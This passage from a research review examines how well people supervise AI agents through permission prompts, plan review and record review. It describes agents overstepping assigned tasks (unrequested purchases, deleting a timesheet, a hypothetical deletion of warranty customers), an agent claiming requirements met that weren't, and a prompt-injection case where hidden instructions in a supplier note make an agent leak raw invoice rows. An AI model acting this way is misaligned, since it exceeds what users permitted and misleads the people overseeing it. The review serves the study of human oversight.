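Some of this indecision was reasonable. A ban on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. For private information, a ban would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 people still chose to be asked. They didn't know what would come up that day, so they may have wanted to decide case by case.

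### Why fewer prompts weren't enough

The people with their own rules saw 40% fewer prompts than those asked about everything, but they approved a much larger share of the overreaching requests. This suggests that receiving too many requests isn't the only reason people approve bad ones.

Selection complicates that comparison. A participant who banned a category never saw prompts about it, so the 66.8% leaves out some of the people most opposed to those actions. Yan warns that the difference in approval rates is therefore not evidence of how the rules affected people's judgement. But selection can't explain the whole difference, because the 60.4% in the table covers every overreaching action, including the 31 that bans blocked, and is still 20 percentage points higher than the rate in the group asked about everything.

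The group with model screening provides a fairer test of whether fewer prompts help, because everyone in it saw all seven cases of overreach. These participants answered ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten deserved a refusal, judged by the assigned task. The instructions said that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. Participants approved 46.1% of the overreach, six points more than those who answered all 18 prompts. With groups this small, the gap could be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts helped. The cookie-banner experiment that varied how often banners appeared found no benefit either.

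The experiment suggests that an ordinary cut in the number of prompts won't restore scrutiny by itself. But it lasted about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to get tired, and even ten prompts is a lot in that time. People might examine a request more closely if they saw one a week.

Why people approved so much is harder to explain. Overreach here means going beyond the assigned task, so many may have wanted what the assistant offered, and buying $12 travel insurance wouldn't do serious harm. Of the people asked about every action, 88% approved the mildest case, a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that case lowers their approval rate for overreach from 40% to 32%.

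Some of the approvals are harder to explain as preferences. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle actions of this kind. Those with their own rules were later asked to approve 56 overreaching actions for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered in the particular case or clicked without much thought. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so users who approve too much may not sense that anything is wrong.

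Yan's study has several weaknesses:

- The website assigned people to designs at random at first, but 19 of the 35 people with their own rules joined later, when everyone new was assigned to that design. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the design did even worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than asking about everything.
- The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules.
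- The gap between own rules and model screening did not survive a correction for making several comparisons. The gap between own rules and asking about everything did.
- No real money or messages were involved.
- Yan worked alone and had no access to an ethics board, so nobody reviewed the study's ethics independently. That concerns the treatment of participants more than the accuracy of the results, although a second researcher might have caught errors. Yan did register the main analyses in advance.

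### Permissions that people can reuse

Narrower rules might work better than four broad categories. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a system that lets the user choose among limits when an agent asks for permission. If the agent asks to search for prices, the user can allow searches only in the sales folder. The system doesn't ask again until the agent tries to go beyond that limit.

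Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt with the options "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". In a questionnaire beforehand, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts stop. They granted a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, but each of ConLeash's permissions had a limit. ConLeash then let 41.9% of the agent's actions through without asking again.

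This is a promising way to save attention, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of getting people to refuse when the agent oversteps. The user still sees a prompt at that moment, and in Yan's experiment people often approved overreach when asked about it. Li and colleagues report which permissions people granted, but not how often they refused when the agent overstepped. Their study was also very small and recruited partly through university mailing lists, and the researchers were testing their own system, with one of them moderating each session.

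Participants did better with specific bans. Li and colleagues had each participant write three bans in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax document to anyone, and ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. It failed on vague bans like "don't touch my photos". Someone who can name what she wants to protect doesn't have to notice the bad request later. The shop owner could have written "never delete a customer with a warranty" if she had thought of warranties before the agent started and the system could tell which customers had one.

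Li and colleagues also tried auto mode on recordings of 50 real coding sessions. It stopped six of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed, and none of those that were merely in the wrong folder or project. They point out that auto mode isn't designed to track earlier permissions, and some of the 291 were probably harmless. But its 89% success with clearly dangerous commands is little evidence that it would stop an ordinary-looking action in the wrong place.

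### Why the detection rates differ so much

A third experiment helps to explain the gap between the testers and Yan's participants. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The researchers gave them one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
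|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People given more information refused slightly more harmless requests, but most of the improvement came from detecting more unsafe ones. People detected an estimated 40% of unsafe requests with the short description and 72% with the fullest version, based on the formula from the kidney-clause experiment. Stating the combined effect, instead of listing the same facts in order, reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the plausible range runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point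 increase.

Wording is therefore a likely reason for the testers' poor results. Yan's participants read sentences such as "Read your private messages", whereas the testers had to judge a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use also display a raw command on one line, the least informative form. The shop owner could easily approve a database query that she would have refused if the prompt had said "permanently delete 138 customers".

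Familiar stakes probably helped too. Anyone can imagine the trouble with announcing publicly that they are away from home, and only 21% of the people asked about every action allowed that post. Seeing the equivalent danger in a shell command takes some technical knowledge, and in the test environment the tester wasn't the one at risk.

The number of prompts in a session can't explain most of the gap. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. Even early in their sessions, the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, while people asked about everything refused 60% of overreach. Prompts from earlier weeks and months may matter more, if the testers were already in the habit of approving them.

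Bad requests were also far more common in the smaller experiments. They made up seven of Yan's 18 actions and half of the volunteers' 12, so people had frequent reasons to stay alert, whereas a tester saw only one in a whole session. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that habituation may become the main danger when violations are rare, as they are in ordinary use.

Finally, participants in Yan's study had no task other than supervision. They were told to answer carefully and to make decisions as if "supervising a new assistant". The testers were coding, and each prompt interrupted them. No experiment has varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown, but a busy person at work is more often in the testers' position than in the participants'.

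The request in these experiments most like the shop owner's step eight was to "permanently delete an old work timesheet", which nobody had asked the assistant to touch. Twelve of the 34 participants who were asked to approve every action approved the deletion, although the request was plainly worded, there were few prompts and they had nothing else to do.

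## Experiments on reviewing whole plans and long records of agent work

A plan's reviewer sees all the steps before any of them runs, and can usually change them. That should make mistakes easier to catch than when prompts arrive one at a time. He et al., who argue for separating an agent's planning from its execution, also ran the most direct test of whether people can repair a plan.

### Six errands and three faulty plans

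In one experiment, 248 people from an online panel supervised an assistant on six everyday jobs in a simulated environment. About half could edit the assistant's plan before it started, and the rest had to accept the plan as it was. Within each half, about half could check and correct each action during execution, while the others only received the result. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

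Each plan was an outline of numbered main steps with details underneath. The assistant turned every main step into exactly one action, such as booking a flight, so it would lose half of a main step that contained two actions. He and colleagues scored the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a plan covered the whole request in enough detail. Three of the six original plans scored 5. The others had these faults:

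- The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades under one main step, so the assistant made only the first.
- The user gave the last five digits of a credit card to pay off, and the plan had no step for finding the full number.
- After booking a television repair, the plan had a last step to notify the user. The assistant had no action for this, and in the automatic run it requested the same repair again.

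The next table combines the groups according to whether people could edit.

| Job | Original plan | Trusted the plan (people who couldn't edit) | Plan score without and with editing | Correct result without and with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 84% | 2.0, 2.3 | 0%, 11% |
| Pay a credit card | Faulty | 84% | 3.0, 2.9 | 75%, 70% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 94% | 3.0, 2.8 | 43%, 44% |
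| Set alarms | Sound | 96% | 5.0, 4.5 | 92%, 78% |
| Book flights | Sound | 85% | 5.0, 4.7 | 94%, 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 5.0, 4.7 | 15%, 12% |

Editing clearly helped with only one job, the currency exchange. The original plan for it never worked, and about 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got the right result. Editing didn't improve the other two faulty plans, and it made the sound ones worse. Correct results fell most for the alarms, from 92% to 78%.

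Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they deleted 394 steps. People can therefore change plans often and still miss what is wrong with them. This is another reason not to treat the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users reject as strong evidence that they notice the faults in plans.

The reason editing did harm is less clear. One participant complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", so some people may have cut details that the assistant needed. A shop owner who shortened her agent's plan to make it readable could cut the backup step.

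### Trusting a plan because it looks right

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted the faulty ones 87% of the time on average, the same rate as for the sound ones. *R* and *b* are therefore equal in the formula from the kidney-clause experiment, so *f*, the share of people who rejected a faulty plan because they had found the fault, is zero.

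This comparison is rough because the plans were for different jobs. However, the faulty plans were all for jobs that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should have made participants more suspicious of them.

A bigger problem is how He and colleagues judged whether trust was justified. They had asked people about the result, but they counted trust as misplaced whenever the plan scored below 5. The credit-card plan lacked a step, but the assistant still paid the card correctly in three-quarters of the unedited cases, so most people who trusted that plan were right about the outcome. Conversely, the plan for the trip to Japan was sound and 81% of people trusted it, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request. The currency exchange is the clearest example of misplaced trust, because the unedited plan always failed and 84% of people trusted it.

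Reading the plan carefully wouldn't have exposed the problem with the Japanese trip, which arose only when the assistant carried out the plan. Checking each action during execution helped some people catch the error, but most still ended up with the wrong trip. Those who could check got it right in 22% or 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. Across all the jobs, about a third of the plans that scored 5 still led to a wrong result, mostly because the assistant filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action.

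Participants who could neither edit nor check anything were the most confident. Taking part in planning increased mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and lowered confidence in the plan. Lower confidence was probably more realistic, because only about half of all results were correct. Participants with more experience of language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at telling good plans from bad.

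Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide some evidence about why people trust such plans. In the second of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written explanation linked to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of the agent's assumptions.

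People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process was reasonable. One participant wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." The exact ranking could be due to chance, because each kind of summary was shown with different questions and received only about two dozen judgements of wrong answers. The reasons people gave are more informative than the ranking because they came up repeatedly.

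The shop owner could reason in the same way. An agent that backs up a list, merges duplicates, corrects postcodes, removes inactive customers and then sends an offer is working in a sensible order. The mistake is in an assumption about which customers she still needs, and the order of the steps doesn't reveal it.

### Ability under good conditions

The assistant in He and colleagues' experiment ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already replaced when the study appeared in 2025. Current agents would probably avoid many of its mistakes. The fault in the currency plan also depended on a rule specific to this assistant. It took only one action for each main step, which participants had learned just minutes before. Someone could understand both trades and still not see that the second would never happen. People might be much better at catching an unwanted step that was plainly worded.

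Other conditions made careful review more likely than it is in ordinary use. A tutorial taught participants how to edit plans and what they were expected to correct, and they could reopen the instructions later. They earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The experiment therefore measures how well people can review a plan when they are trained and paid to do it, rather than how often they review plans in ordinary use. A user in a hurry to send a newsletter has had no tutorial and may not look for faults at all.

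The plans left something out, combined two actions or added a pointless step, but none overreached by including something a user would forbid.

### Finding errors in a finished record

Some users skip the plan and look at the agent's record after the agent has finished. This record can be much longer than the plan because it describes every step the agent took and may include dozens of screenshots. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people use Magentic-UI for three jobs at once. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

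The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three arrived at the correct saving. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent had left the aquarium's official website, even though they thought this defeated the purpose of the task.

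For the third study, the researchers built a display that combined the full record with the checklist and the list of assumptions. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with the ordinary record and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary record | New display | Hedges' *g* |
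|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Average time when the user caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when the user missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary, which makes it possible to compare effects on seconds with effects on ratings. It is

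*g* = *J* × (*M*₂ − *M*₁) ÷ *s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages, *s* is the standard deviation and *J* is a correction for small samples. For the time people took to catch a wrong answer, the difference is 41 seconds and the standard deviation about 62, which gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

A large *g* can still be very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the *g* of −0.65 runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for the *g* of 0.85 runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. The calculation of that second interval also treats several judgements by the same person as if they came from different people.

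The accuracy figures amount to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary record and 37 with the new display. A calculation from the published averages shows that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display helped them accept two more correct answers but catch no more errors, and it made them more confident about the errors they missed.

The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. But participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real advantage of one display over the other.

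A diagram of an agent's steps can still help people find some errors. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's work as a workflow diagram recalled more of its main steps than people who read it as a chat. In one job, the agent read a list of existing reviews but didn't use it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. This was hard to see in the spreadsheet, but the diagram showed the missing connection. A diagram won't help much if the steps connect properly but one of them contains a wrong price.

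### When every step is acceptable

Reading each request carefully may not be enough, even if no request contains an error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from one supplier contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor.

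Suppose the agent had asked permission for each of three actions:

1. Read the invoices.
2. Write report.csv.
3. Send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has good reason to approve all three actions. The agent has to read the invoices to do the job, it has to put the totals somewhere, and the auditor is the right recipient. But together they send the auditor exactly what the user said to withhold. She approved each action without agreeing to this result, even though she may have read every prompt in full.

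The study calls this a cumulative violation, whereas a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in a single request. Approving a plan first might not have prevented it. The plan would have been to reconcile the invoices, prepare a summary and send it, and the user would have been right to approve that. The agent departed from the plan only after it read the supplier's note, so the user could approve both the plan and every action without consenting to what happened.

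To catch this, a reviewer has to know where the attachment came from. The researchers' system therefore keeps a record of each file's ancestry. If the agent reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and then writes a new file *z*′, the new file inherits all their ancestors:

*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

So report.csv counts as derived from the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent calls it. A proper summary would too, because its totals are calculated from those rows. The system therefore also needs a record of what the agent did with the rows.

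The approval screen repeats the user's original restriction and adds a sentence about the combined effect, in this case that an attachment containing material from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. Of the four kinds of prompt in the experiment, this one led to the fewest unsafe approvals, though its advantage over a full log of the same facts was uncertain. People answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with this screen and 57% with a short description of the action, whereas simplified privacy notices did little to improve understanding.

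People still approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations with it, compared with 29 of 80 with the log. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved seven of 30 with either screen. These numbers are small, but they are no evidence that one sentence is enough to explain a long chain.

The researchers also tested their system without any people. It detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. Reviewing actions one at a time therefore misses most violations of this kind, even when fatigue isn't a factor. When the system could block actions, two small AI models carried out forbidden actions in 13 of 240 runs, down from 110. Blocking also stopped them from finishing eight harmless jobs they would otherwise have completed.

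These tests relied on an accurate record of almost everything the agent did. With an incomplete record, the system detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. The people in the approval experiment always saw true statements about the combined effect, so it is unknown how often they would catch a false one. The green ticks in the other study are a reason to worry that they might miss false statements.

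### Asking about the plan's assumptions

The checklist and the combined-effect statement both draw attention to something a list of steps leaves out. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks and an AI system that produced both a plan and a draft. Some plans had missing, wrong, unnecessary or misplaced steps.

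Before judging the draft, some participants had to answer short questions about the plan. One group had to identify its hidden assumptions, a second answered what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. A fourth group answered no questions. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance, meaning uncritical acceptance of the AI's work, the most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Asking both sets was no improvement and may have made things worse. Participants, however, thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

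For example, the agent might ask the shop owner, "This plan assumes you no longer need customers who haven't bought anything for two years. Is that right?" This would give her a good chance of remembering the warranties. The agent wouldn't need to know about the warranties to ask this, only to recognise that it had assumed something.

However, Ghosh's participants looked at the plan after the system had already written its draft, so they were using the plan to check finished work rather than to decide whether the work should start. A poor draft is easy to throw away. Users might also stop thinking about the questions after answering a hundred.

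Users can also check an agent's work at intervals. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work at intermediate points reduced task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it to confirming only at the end. This is presumably because an early mistake spoils the steps that depend on it. But saving time doesn't necessarily mean catching more harmful steps, and watching an agent closely can be difficult. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had the agent's written plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other. Eight described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

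Some users avoid part of the problem by helping to write the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who revise plans with their agents and suggest solutions before work starts. A user who has discussed a step with the agent knows what it says. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could edit the text, but they couldn't ask the assistant why it had included a step.

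### Plans with a harmful step

A limited search found no experiment that varies the length of a plan or hides a harmful step in one, but several come close. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some of the plans are wrong, but they have similar numbers of steps by design. The jobs in the invoice study had up to 12 steps and included planted violations, but people judged one action at a time. The plans that He and Ghosh used contained mistakes, but not actions that a user would want to forbid.

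So nobody seems to have tested the shop owner's situation, in which eleven steps are fine and one, written in plain English, does something she would refuse. An experiment could have people work with a customer list for half an hour, long enough to learn about the warranties, and then ask an agent to tidy it. The agent would propose a plan of five, 12 or 30 steps. Half the plans would include a step, at a random position, that deletes the warranty holders. The other half would be harmless, so that the researchers could measure how often people refuse a plan for other reasons. As in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, participants wouldn't know that the study was about their approvals.

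If people caught the deletion in 50% of the short plans and 30% of the long ones, the experiment would need roughly 90 to 100 people for each length to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That count excludes people who received harmless plans. The experiment would need more people if hardly anyone caught the deletion at any length.
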